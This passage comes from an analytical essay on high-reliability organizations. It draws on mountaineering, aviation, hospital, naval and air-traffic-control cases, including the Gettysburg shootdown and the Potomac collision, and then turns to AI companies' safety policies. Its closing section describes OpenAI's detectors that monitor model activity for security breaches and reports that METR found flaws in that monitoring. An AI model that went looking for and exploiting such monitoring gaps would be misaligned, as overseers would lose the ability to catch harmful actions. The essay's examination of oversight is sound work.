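One suggestion is to consider a rule that the captain always monitors and the co-pilot always flies. This would help under any of the three explanations, because the person with the most authority and experience would do the checking. But captains might lose some flying skill, and no airline has yet shown that the change prevents accidents.

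### Hierarchy in the Himalayas

Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) studied whether hierarchy helps or harms teams in danger. According to the business school INSEAD, they used records of 5,104 Himalayan expeditions over about a century, with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures had more climbers reach the summit and more climbers die. The pattern did not appear among people climbing alone, which suggests that it came from how team members dealt with one another rather than from individual boldness.

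The researchers argue that hierarchy helps a team coordinate but discourages its junior members from reporting trouble, which would make the team coherent but poor at correcting its own mistakes. However, nobody recorded what the climbers said to each other, and a country's average culture is a crude measure of how one team behaved. Teams that seldom turn back would also reach more summits and suffer more deaths, even if everyone spoke freely and agreed to go on.

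The researchers want teams to keep their leaders and the coordination that hierarchy provides, while giving juniors a recognized way to speak up. Some surgical teams do this by putting a nurse in charge of the safety checklist.

### Getting juniors to speak

American Airlines required co-pilots to speak up long before most airlines trained them to be assertive. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation (1990) quotes the rule, which had by then been in the airline's procedures for more than 25 years. A captain may ignore the co-pilot's advice as often as he likes, but the airline holds the co-pilot responsible for "always offering such advice", so the captain cannot order the co-pilot to stop.

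The rule leaves the captain's authority intact but makes it a breach of duty for the co-pilot to stay silent. A timid co-pilot can also cite the rule as the reason for an unwelcome remark. The article argues that co-pilots will stop giving advice if the company doesn't support them in this way. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures on whether American's co-pilots spoke up more than others.

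Surveys on the same problem usually measure psychological safety, the belief that one can raise a problem or admit a mistake without being humiliated or punished. Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer and found that teams with more psychological safety were more willing to ask for help and discuss errors. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed staff in 23 newborn intensive care units. People in lower-status professions felt less safe, but the gap was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated their views.

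Both studies asked people about their teams only once, so they cannot show that the leaders' behavior caused the difference. A leader may find it easier to be inviting in a team that already talks openly. Experiments are more convincing on this point. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) summarizes simulations in which juniors spoke up more often, or sooner, when leaders encouraged them or used inclusive language. The leaders in these simulations kept their rank and changed only their behavior, but nobody was in real danger.

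Airlines have tried to teach the same behavior since the early 1980s through crew resource management (CRM), which began as training to make captains less domineering and co-pilots less timid. CRM became mandatory for all pilots in 1995. A 2008 meta-analysis by O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a moderate effect on knowledge. This is good evidence that people learn what the courses teach, but not that the training reduces crashes.

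Hospital programs have had similar, though smaller, effects. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven studies of HRO methods in health care. The best comparison among them is by Sawyer and colleagues (2025), who studied the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans. They compared the 18 facilities where the VHA first introduced an HRO program with 121 others.

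On a staff survey, ratings for openness about errors rose by 4.95 points at the first 18 facilities and 3.25 at the rest, while ratings for teamwork rose by 4.87 and 4.41. Ratings for trust showed no significant difference. Staff at the 18 facilities also reported more safety events. The VHA did not choose the 18 at random, and most of the improvement in openness and teamwork also occurred at the other facilities, so the program probably added only a little.

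More speaking up has the best support of the three outcomes, because experiments, training evaluations and a large hospital comparison gave consistent results.

### Whether anyone listens

Co-pilots speak up in real emergencies. Noort and colleagues analyzed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, which contained 14,128 turns of speech by captains, co-pilots and flight engineers. A crew member voiced a safety concern in all but two of the accidents. One exception was the bombing of Air India Flight 182.

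This result undermines the popular belief that crews stay silent out of politeness before a crash, but the criterion is easy to meet. A crew counts as having spoken up if one person raises one concern at any point, however late or mild. Transcripts also cannot show a co-pilot's unspoken worries.

In 82 of the 158 accidents where Noort and colleagues could judge the replies, the crew responded well to every warning. On one American military flight, the co-pilot remarked on the number of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew did not react in time and 24 people died. In other accidents, nobody responded to the warning. On Kalitta Flight 808, a flight engineer warned twice about the plane's falling airspeed while the rest of the crew concentrated on finding a strobe light near the runway, and the plane stalled and crashed.

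Juniors spoke up less in accidents where crews listened badly, but listening accounted for only about 4 or 5 percent of the variation in speaking up. Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened less to juniors than to captains, and that listening improved after CRM began. The paper describes both of these results as highly significant, but the printed test statistics are too small for that. This is probably a misprint, but both results need confirmation.

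Surprisingly, crews in the later accidents voiced fewer concerns than crews in the earlier ones. Studying only accidents could explain this, even if CRM did not make pilots quieter. If the training works, crews that speak up early and get a good response land safely, so their conversations never appear in accident transcripts. The sample would then increasingly consist of flights on which nobody spoke up in time. Nobody can settle the question without recordings from ordinary flights.

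Newer research has begun to include cases that ended well. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) examined 45 transcripts from crashes and near misses. They argue that a crew that engages with a concern, rather than just acknowledging it, can build a shared and accurate picture of the danger. Pandolfo's doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025), analyzed 412 incidents and found that good listening helped teams regain their understanding of a situation, which made incidents less severe.

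These findings are promising, but they are recent and come from one small group of researchers. Researchers in this field have also not agreed on what to measure. *Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) found 36 terms and definitions for how people respond to safety concerns. There is therefore much less evidence that an organization can get leaders to act on warnings than that it can get juniors to give them.

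### Why better teams report more errors

Edmondson (1996) studied eight units in two hospitals and found that those with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded rates of medication errors, although she had expected them to make fewer. Her explanation was that their staff were more willing to discuss errors, so more were detected. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people talked. The ranking closely matched the number of errors detected.

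Eight units are too few to establish a general law, but the logic is sound. Suppose a ward makes 1,000 errors a year and staff report 30 percent of them, or 300. A new manager then cuts errors to 800 and makes staff comfortable enough to report half, or 400. Reports have risen by a third even though the ward makes a fifth fewer errors. A director who disciplines the ward over the higher number can easily bring it back down, because staff will stop reporting.

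Changes in reporting rates are hard to interpret. Sculli and colleagues (2022) followed a single veterans' hospital, the Truman VA Medical Center, through an HRO program from 2016 to 2018. Reports of events without serious harm rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while reports of near misses that could have caused serious harm fell from 104 to 42. A successful program should produce this pattern, but it could also appear if staff started to classify borderline cases as less serious.

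The comparison of 18 VHA facilities with 121 others is ambiguous in the same way. Events that caused temporary harm rose slightly at the 18 and fell at the others. Morales and colleagues attribute the rise to better reporting and detection. That may be right, but a program that hurt patients would have produced the same numbers. A rise in reports is good news only if results do not worsen on another measure that does not depend on people's willingness to report.

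The number of reports that reach senior managers may also affect how safe they think a hospital is, because a manager who hears of few errors has little reason to worry, even if staff are not reporting them. Goldstein and colleagues (2017) surveyed 136 leaders of Canadian hospitals and found that medical and nursing leaders were more likely than board members and administrators to see problems with safety. Only 28 of the respondents were board members or administrators, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

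### Whether harm falls

Deaths and permanent injuries are harder to overlook than minor errors, so they are a better test. The main hospital evaluations disagree about them.

| Study | Design | Reporting | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lyren and colleagues, 2017** | 32 children's hospitals, before and after | Not compared | Fell by 32% |
| **Sculli and colleagues, 2022** | One VHA hospital, before and after | Reports of less serious events rose by 59% | No significant change |
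| **Sawyer and colleagues, 2025** | 18 VHA facilities compared with 121 others | Higher at the 18 | No significant difference |
| **Randall and colleagues, 2021** | 25 children's hospitals at one time | Not compared | No significant link to overall HRO score |

The children's hospitals in the first study had the best results. Their rate of serious safety events fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 days of patient care between 2012 and 2015, and eight of nine common complications of hospital treatment also became rarer. But the study had no comparison group, so the program's effect can't be separated from the effects of other safety work that hospitals were doing in those years.

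Morales and colleagues conclude that HRO programs reduce harm to patients, but these studies do not support a conclusion that strong. They did not grade the studies for quality, and they say in their discussion that serious events fell at the Truman hospital, although their table shows no change. The one large study with a comparison group found no difference.

The programs may still work, because serious events are so rare that a study can miss a real fall in them. At the children's hospitals' rates, a hospital with 100,000 patient days a year would go from about eight serious events a year to five, a difference that chance could easily produce. Eighteen such hospitals would have about 140 events a year, enough to detect a fall of a third but probably not one of a tenth. The VHA study counted only deaths and permanent injuries, so it may have had fewer events.

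Staff do not seem to be physically safer either. *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation* (2025) compared 124 VHA facilities that had started the program in 2019, 2021 or 2022. It found no significant link between the program and injuries that staff suffered while lifting and moving patients, though adequate staffing did matter.

Airlines have become much safer, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to CRM. Becker and Ayton report that fatal accidents fell from about three per million flights in the 1960s to below one by 1990 and below 0.5 from 2000. Much of the improvement therefore came before CRM was mandatory, and aircraft, engines and navigation also improved throughout the period.

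Estimates of how many accidents better teamwork could prevent also vary widely. The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 169 accidents involving major American airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found about 15, or 9 percent, in which pilots had not used CRM properly. In one of them, a 1994 crash in Charlotte that killed 37 people, the captain gave a wrong order and the first officer did not question it. Becker and Ayton found poor teamwork in 88 percent of the events they could assess. Their figure is higher partly because they left out accidents with purely technical causes. They also counted many cases in which one pilot could have corrected the other but did not, and such missed chances are easy to find in hindsight.

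Some hospitals claim far more than the evaluations show. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes on an online forum, questions a hospital program's report that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The doubt is justified because the hospital's own specialists decided which incidents to investigate, and an incident counted only if care had departed from the accepted standard. According to the notes, hospitals, carriers and power plants also usually learn quickly when someone has made a mistake, while feedback in AI research is much slower. An AI developer that adopted these methods could count how often its staff raised concerns, but might wait years to find out whether those concerns had prevented any harm.

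## What archives and accident investigations show

Serious accidents are too rare in most of these organizations for statistics to explain them, so researchers also study single cases. Investigators can often use logs, recordings and witnesses to work out who knew about a danger, whom they told and what happened next, which they couldn't learn from a survey. Their findings are generally less flattering to HROs than those of the field studies. Two of the most detailed recent investigations concern a Navy carrier group and air traffic control, the kinds of organization the Berkeley researchers admired most.

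### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote the best-known critique of HRO research, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), from declassified records of the American nuclear forces. The book opens by contrasting HRO theory with Perrow's theory of normal accidents, according to a 2004 review. Sagan found a series of near-accidents, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The nuclear forces should have been an easy case for HRO theory, because they had strict discipline, layers of safeguards and leaders with every reason to avoid an accidental war, and no such war had happened.

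One false alarm began around midnight on October 25 at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota. A guard mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The Air Force had connected this alarm to others at bases across the region, so that sabotage at one would alert the rest. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, and it set off the klaxon signaling nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots had reason to think that a war had begun. They were already moving when Duluth reported the mistake, and somebody drove a car onto the runway to stop them.

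The alarm network was a safeguard, but it also allowed a bear in Minnesota to send pilots in Wisconsin to their planes. Sagan argued that redundancy often has this side effect, because each added device creates new connections that can fail in unforeseen ways. But people caught the error within minutes by improvising, so an HRO researcher could cite the same night as evidence of resilience. Which interpretation is right depends on how much of the outcome was luck, and one incident is not enough to tell.

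The absence of an accidental war does not establish that nuclear weapons were handled safely either. By 1993 the United States had possessed them for 48 years. If accidental wars occur at random and at a constant rate, 48 years without one is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true rate as high as one every 16 years, which would not be safe. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from near-accidents, and it matters whether organizations learn from them.

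Sagan thought these organizations learn badly because of blame and politics. A unit that reports a near-accident invites punishment, and its commanders may find it easier to describe the event as proof that the safeguards worked. Secrecy keeps the details from other units that may have the same fault. Rochlin and colleagues had thought stable rank made frank argument possible aboard ship, but Sagan saw that military discipline can also produce a loyalty that hides mistakes from outsiders. Both may be correct, since sailors can be candid with each other about an error that their commanders would rather not report to Washington.

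In 1994, La Porte and Rochlin defended their work. La Porte argued in "A Strawman Speaks Up", as the title suggests, that Sagan had attacked a theory the group did not hold. They had described how a few organizations achieved unusual reliability, but had not promised that anyone who copied them would be safe. Sagan's reply, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", kept the focus on power and the conflicting interests of people inside an organization.

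La Porte and Rochlin were right about their own papers, which contain many caveats. Later writers were less careful when they turned those papers' descriptions into habits for any organization to adopt, and Sagan's objections apply fully to these writers. Leveson and colleagues place Sagan in the same school as Perrow, but Sagan's argument is less fatalistic in one respect, because blame and secrecy are not properties of a technology and an organization might reduce them without rebuilding its machines.

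### How a cruiser shot down a friendly jet

The aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* entered the Red Sea with its escorts on December 14, 2024, to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that had been firing missiles and drones at ships. The Berkeley researchers never saw a carrier at war, and the *Truman*'s deployment supplies some of the missing evidence. In less than five months, the group shot down one of its own jets, collided with a merchant ship and lost two more jets in accidents, though nobody died.

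The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defense. On the night of December 21 (GMT), its crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at both. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident partly to a lack of joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup, which the Navy's submariners also practice, means stepping in when a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

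The trouble had started weeks before. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's air strikes on Yemen. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by an Indian Air Force officer named Shukla, cites the Navy's redacted report to show that the cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the fighters that were to defend the group.

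The cruiser's equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones was also unreliable. It had failed about eleven times a day over the previous week and five times in the last five hours. The crew sensibly reset it each time but did not report the failures upward, although the group's standing orders called for fully working equipment. As a result, the admiral's staff on the carrier did not know that the cruiser might mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. TWZ reports that even the people on watch aboard the cruiser at the time of the shootdown did not know that the equipment was not working.

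Earlier in the evening, the Houthis had responded to the strikes faster than expected, and the group had reassigned some of the returning strike jets to defend the ships. Air Force Times reports that this surprised the captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. His crew later came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

| Greenwich time | What happened | What people knew |
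|---|---|---|
| **11:23 p.m.** | The cruiser's crew detects two incoming aircraft | The first jet has already checked in with the carrier for landing, but the cruiser's crew has it as unknown |
| **11:24 or 11:25** | The cruiser announces by radio that it is engaging, and fires | The jet's crew sees the launch and assumes that the target is a Houthi weapon |
| **About 40 seconds later** | The cruiser fires at the second jet | Its crew has seen the first jet hit and knows that it is the next target |
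| **11:25** | A voice on the radio calls "Stop shooting at us" | The strike group's lawyer sees friendly markings on the supposed missile |
| **Until about 11:30** | The group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire | Word is spreading that the target may have been friendly |

The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander may act on his own judgment unless a superior forbids it, so silence from the carrier amounted to permission. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators believed the admiral should have stopped the second shot. They also concluded that people on watch across the group had the information and time to prevent the incident.

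That judgment seems harsh for the second shot, which came about forty seconds after the first. The silence that followed is much harder to excuse, because the cruiser's crew was tracking a third friendly aircraft and for almost five minutes the battle watch captain did nothing to stop them from firing at it. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

Kevin Eyer, a retired cruiser captain, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published in early 2025, months before the Navy released its findings. He writes that at least two operators on the cruiser had evidence that the jet was friendly. One had received a correct reply from the jet's identification equipment, but the crew then shut down part of the radar to handle a helicopter, and when the jet reappeared on their screens they labeled it a missile. Another recognized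 the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. On the carrier, a woman announced over the air defense circuit that the jet was a friend, but she did not persist.

Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the official findings, though the two accounts fit together well. If he is right, the operators reported what they knew, but too quietly or through the wrong channel to reach a captain who had perhaps a minute to decide. An organization that wants juniors to correct their superiors that quickly has to give them a way to do it that the superior cannot miss, and practice in using it.

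Stopping was also more dangerous here than on a flight deck. A sailor who wrongly waves off a plane wastes some fuel, but an operator who wrongly persuaded the captain to hold fire might have let a missile hit the ship. Juniors could reasonably want more certainty before telling him to stop. But saying "that one may be friendly" would have been much less risky, and would have left the decision with the captain, as the air traffic controllers' questions do.

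Shukla concludes that command by negation suits a force whose equipment is all working, and that with known faults the group should have tightened central control. He is right that a superior cannot sensibly veto decisions without knowing how unreliable the information behind them is. However, central control would have given the decision to the carrier's staff, whose reply took almost five minutes and was not useful. Under either arrangement, somebody had to tell the carrier that the cruiser's identification equipment kept failing.

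The Navy did learn from the incident. It found the identification fault on other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting software. The admiral overseeing the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of commands, the opposite of what Sagan would have predicted. But the public version leaves out names and many of the conclusions, and officials declined to say whom they had disciplined. Aircrew accounts had already reached social media. Investigators found that the crew was upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat. Withholding names may encourage witnesses to be frank, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Navy blamed the people who had sent the group out so poorly trained.

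### Three more accidents in the same group

On February 12, 2025, the *Truman* collided with a merchant ship, the *Besiktas-M*, near Port Said, Egypt. Eight sailors were near the point of impact. The Navy removed the *Truman*'s captain within days. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators blamed poor teamwork on the bridge. They compared the accident with two destroyer collisions in 2017 that killed 17 sailors, after which the Navy had promised to address overwork and inadequate training. As with the *Enterprise* and Bishop Rock, the failure was on the bridge rather than the flight deck, though two accidents almost forty years apart do not establish a pattern.

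On April 28, the carrier turned sharply to avoid a ballistic missile, and the bridge did not announce the turn. Sailors in the hangar were moving a jet out of the way so they could close a door. The jet's brakes failed as the ship leaned, and it rolled into the sea with its tractor. The sailors had followed the procedures in force at the time. Authority to stop the move did not help them because they did not know the ship was about to turn. The Navy's procedures now require aircraft to stay tied down during such maneuvers.

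The accident on May 6 matters most for HRO research because it involved the arresting gear. A cable failed as a jet landed, and the crew ejected before the plane went over the side. Task & Purpose reports that sailors had reassembled part of the gear incorrectly that morning. The man responsible for checking it probably never inspected it. Many of the sailors barely understood how the gear worked, and a switch from day to night shifts had left them tired enough to take shortcuts.

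The Berkeley researchers had been most impressed by the dozen or so people who listen as the crew sets this gear for each landing. Those listeners can hear a wrong weight but not a part that somebody has put back incorrectly, so in practice nobody was checking for incorrect reassembly. An observer who spent a week studying the radio net might easily have missed this.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

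At 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted helicopter route that passed directly beneath the path of airliners descending to that runway.

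*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, written for Congress by the NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy, gives the fullest account. The airport's tower could assign one controller to airplanes and another to helicopters. On the night of the collision, a single controller handled both, although enough staff were on duty to separate the jobs. In the last twenty minutes before the collision, he was responsible for seven to twelve aircraft at a time.

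Ten to fifteen minutes before the collision, the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" and considered asking for a second controller to take the helicopters. Then one helicopter left the area, and he decided he could manage. He later said he would have asked if two more had arrived. Traffic built up again only in the last two minutes, when he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions. By then, arranging a handover would have taken attention he could not spare.

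The tower's procedures and training documents had no guidance on when or how a controller should ask for relief. He therefore had to judge his own limits when he was close to them, which is probably when people judge them worst. A rule such as splitting the positions whenever one person has ten aircraft would have prompted a split during the earlier peak. It would also sometimes have split them unnecessarily, and some controllers preferred having one person do both jobs because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

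Two other people might have noticed that he needed help. The assistant controller working with him was responsible for watching for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the collision alarm sounded. The supervisor, who decided whether to split the positions, had been in that post for more than two hours, and the rules on breaks covered controllers but not supervisors. He told investigators that a second controller wasn't needed because there was only one helicopter at a time, but there had been five during the earlier peak and five again shortly before the collision.

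La Porte and Consolini had seen extra controllers join a busy sector without being asked. That habit depends on colleagues noticing the workload, and in this tower the supervisor did not notice it. It may also work less well when the workload builds up over two minutes rather than half an hour.

The controller warned the helicopter about the jet two minutes before the collision. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that he could see it and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. But static had removed the word "circling" from the warning, which meant that the jet was going to turn toward runway 33. About twenty seconds before impact, after the alarm had sounded, the controller asked whether they still had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for just under a second, which blocked the words "pass behind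 that".

Homendy faults the controller for not ordering the aircraft to turn, climb or descend, and for not alerting both crews. He had full authority to do both and no superior to defy, but his attention lapsed. Controllers at the airport had so often let pilots keep clear of each other by eye, and with such success, that he expected it to work again. Training people to speak up to their superiors would not have helped much here.

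### Years of warnings about the route

After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the same tower proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group recalled that higher managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) never explained why they had not adopted it.

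The group then suggested marking the most dangerous places as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots concern movement on the ground and did not fit its specification for such charts. This may have been correct about chart design, but it did not deal with the danger, and the agency could have marked the places using another term.

Between January 2011 and August 2023, people filed 520 reports of trouble at the airport, roughly forty a year, through a confidential program for air traffic staff. Controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable using the program. But the FAA had no standard measure of when two aircraft are too close, so it could not easily compare this airport with others or see whether the danger was growing.

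Some information also never reached the people who could have used it. Only the FAA's quality assurance staff reviewed the preliminary reports from another of its safety programs. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. One operator that found out changed its own procedures, which it already had the authority to do.

The Army's record shows that an organization can miss hazards even when its people feel free to report them. Investigators found that frontline personnel in the helicopter unit were comfortable raising concerns, yet pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. The Army also had no program for analyzing its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know that they often flew above the maximum altitude for the route. Pilots cannot report coming close to an airliner if they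 do not realize it happened.

Fear was more of a problem elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organization. One safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final, and then described harassment for objecting to unsafe practices. At the NTSB's hearing, staff had to seat managers apart from their subordinates because of concern that the managers were influencing the answers. After the accident, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers, although the refusals to change the route had come from above them. This supports Sagan's argument about blame, because other managers could easily conclude that running the office closest to an accident endangers a career more than ignoring that office's warnings.

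### Operating decisions and policy decisions

Frontline staff in these cases had considerable authority over operating decisions but very little over policy decisions about how the system was set up.

| Decision | Kind | Who saw a problem | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turning one helicopter away from one jet** | Operating | The controller | The controller |
| **Splitting the two control positions** | Operating | The controller | The tower's supervisor |
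| **Where Route 4 lay** | Policy | A group of tower controllers | Senior FAA managers |
| **Firing at an approaching aircraft** | Operating | People on the cruiser and the carrier | The cruiser's captain, or the admiral |
| **How long the ships trained together** | Policy | Members of the strike group's staff | The Navy's fleet commanders |

Controllers could keep a helicopter away from a jet, but they could not move the route, even collectively. Their authority to correct single flights did not gradually give them influence over the policy. It may even have reduced their influence, because each successful separation made the route look acceptable for another day.

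Homendy describes a "make it work" attitude in the tower. When more planes arrived than the controllers could comfortably space out, they sent some to runway 33 and relied on pilots to keep clear of each other by eye. Staff who suggested accepting fewer arrivals often met resistance. The controllers' skill protected passengers in the short run but also hid from managers how much the schedule depended on it. Managers who hear only that the tower handled the traffic may add more flights.

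The Navy had the same gap between those who noticed a problem and those who could fix it. A member of the strike group's staff told investigators that two days of sailing together had left no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The crew had not chosen to train so little, and could not make up for it on the night of the shootdown. Eyer alleges that the cruiser had performed badly in training and that the Navy certified it anyway because it had too few ships to send another. A senior official replied in general terms that fleet commanders do not certify unready units, but acknowledged that 18,000 positions at sea were vacant. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk.

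The same problem had appeared in the 2017 collisions. In *Fight the Ship*, Miller, Rose and Faturechi (2019) described the crew of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* as young, tired and poorly trained, and found that officials had ignored warnings for years before the destroyer collided with another ship.

Operating decisions can also become policy without anyone deciding that they should. Combining two control positions on a quiet evening is an operating decision, but if supervisors do it every evening, it becomes the way the tower works. The tower had once required supervisors to log the reason for combining the positions but dropped the rule; Homendy's account dates the change to 2023 in one place and June 2024 in another. Without the log, managers could not see how often supervisors combined the positions, and supervisors no longer had to think of a reason. The NTSB recommended a logging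 requirement for every tower in the country. Logging takes little effort and lets managers see when a practice is becoming routine, and the cruiser's crew could have used a similar log for its resets.

The FAA could have been required to answer a safety proposal by a fixed date, with reasons that the controllers could dispute. The nuclear plant that Bourrier called A2 came close to this for its maintenance procedures, with a committee of senior managers that met every morning. Giving frontline staff a veto over policy would go too far, because senior managers see more of the airspace than the controllers at one airport, and moving a helicopter route may only bring it closer to something else.

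An outside body can also press for an answer, but the NTSB can only recommend changes. In 2016, after two midair collisions, it asked the FAA to train controllers using those accidents as case studies. The FAA provided training that did not discuss them and said it would do no more. In 2023 the NTSB closed the matter, calling the FAA's response unacceptable. None of the controllers on duty at the time of the Potomac collision knew the term for the risk-management method that the FAA said it had taught.

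The distinction matters for a single AI leader because many of its most dangerous choices would be policy decisions, such as how quickly to release models or how much testing to require. A company might let any engineer pause a training run and still set a schedule that makes their warnings come too late. Outsiders would then find the company's record of pauses reassuring, much as they did the tower's record of safe landings.

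### What accidents leave out

Investigators start from a failure and work backwards, so they rarely learn how often the same conditions produced no harm. Suppose the tower combined its two positions on nine evenings out of ten. Even if combining them made no difference to safety, a collision would have a 90% chance of happening on one of those evenings. The NTSB has other reasons to think combining them did make a difference, including research on workload and the controller's own account, but the accident alone could not establish this.

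The same is true of forceful backup. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the shootdown. Sailors may have corrected their officers during many of those attacks, and nobody would have opened an investigation. Counting only the night when backup failed makes it look worse than it is.

Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer than they were. After each of the 520 reports about the airport, more than a year passed without a collision. A manager who ignored them all would have seemed right for more than a decade, and presumably managers at other airports have ignored similar reports and still seem right. This explains how reasonable people could get used to such reports, though it does not excuse the FAA, because controllers had described the specific place and kind of accident. Investigators of the shootdown had months to assemble information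 that the crew had about two minutes to interpret.

The independence of the investigators matters too. The Navy investigated its own officers and decided what to publish. The NTSB is separate from the FAA and criticized it severely, although the FAA repeatedly failed to hand over information it had promised. Sagan could study only recorded incidents that the government had later declassified, so his archives probably omit many near-accidents, including some that crews handled well.

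Even so, a few well-documented failures can disprove a strong claim. The *Gettysburg* is a counterexample to the claim that rank, training and a duty to speak up are enough to make an organization correct itself. Estimating how much those things help also requires data from ordinary days. Since the collision, the FAA has started to collect some by using aircraft positions to count close encounters between airplanes and helicopters nationwide. Those counts include flights on which nobody noticed anything wrong, so researchers could use them to compare towers that split their control positions with towers that combine them.

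## What the record of AI developers shows

Investigators could establish what a controller at Reagan National was authorized to change. It is harder to work out what an engineer at a leading AI company can do about a fault, because the companies' published rules mostly cover decisions by senior people.

### Who may stop a run or a release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that ties precautions to what a model can do. If tests suggest a model could, for example, help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the company must strengthen its safeguards. None of the three policies gives a junior employee the right to halt a training run or a release on their own judgment.

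Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Even the company's own safety experts can therefore only advise a delay.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the release of a model with dangerous abilities only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The newsletter *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin. That seems fair, since the section mentions escalation procedures but doesn't explain how a worried researcher would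 start one.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026). Any company is free to pause its own work, but a commitment is more useful to an engineer, who can point to it as a submariner points to the plan, instead of having to persuade executives that the situation is bad enough.

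The nearest thing to stop authority is a rule for OpenAI's on-call teams. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

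As on a flight deck, the rule is to stop when in doubt, without waiting for proof of danger. But the rule applies only after the monitoring system has raised its most serious alarm, so it gives engineers no new right to call a pause when they are uneasy about something the system missed. OpenAI also does not explain who may overrule a pause, which matters if the pause would stop an expensive training run.

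The rule also depends on the detectors. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI, which had begun to widen the monitoring by August, then widened it further.

### How staff can report a breach

An employee who cannot stop the work may still be able to report concerns about it. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously report possible breaches to a Responsible Scaling Officer. In early 2026 the company added more reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries. The informal option is sensible because someone who is unsure whether a rule has been broken will probably hesitate to file a formal complaint.

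Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has provided a further check. Its members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust can ask for outside review of the company's risk reports and approves the reviewers, which partly addresses the worry that a company will pick a lenient examiner.

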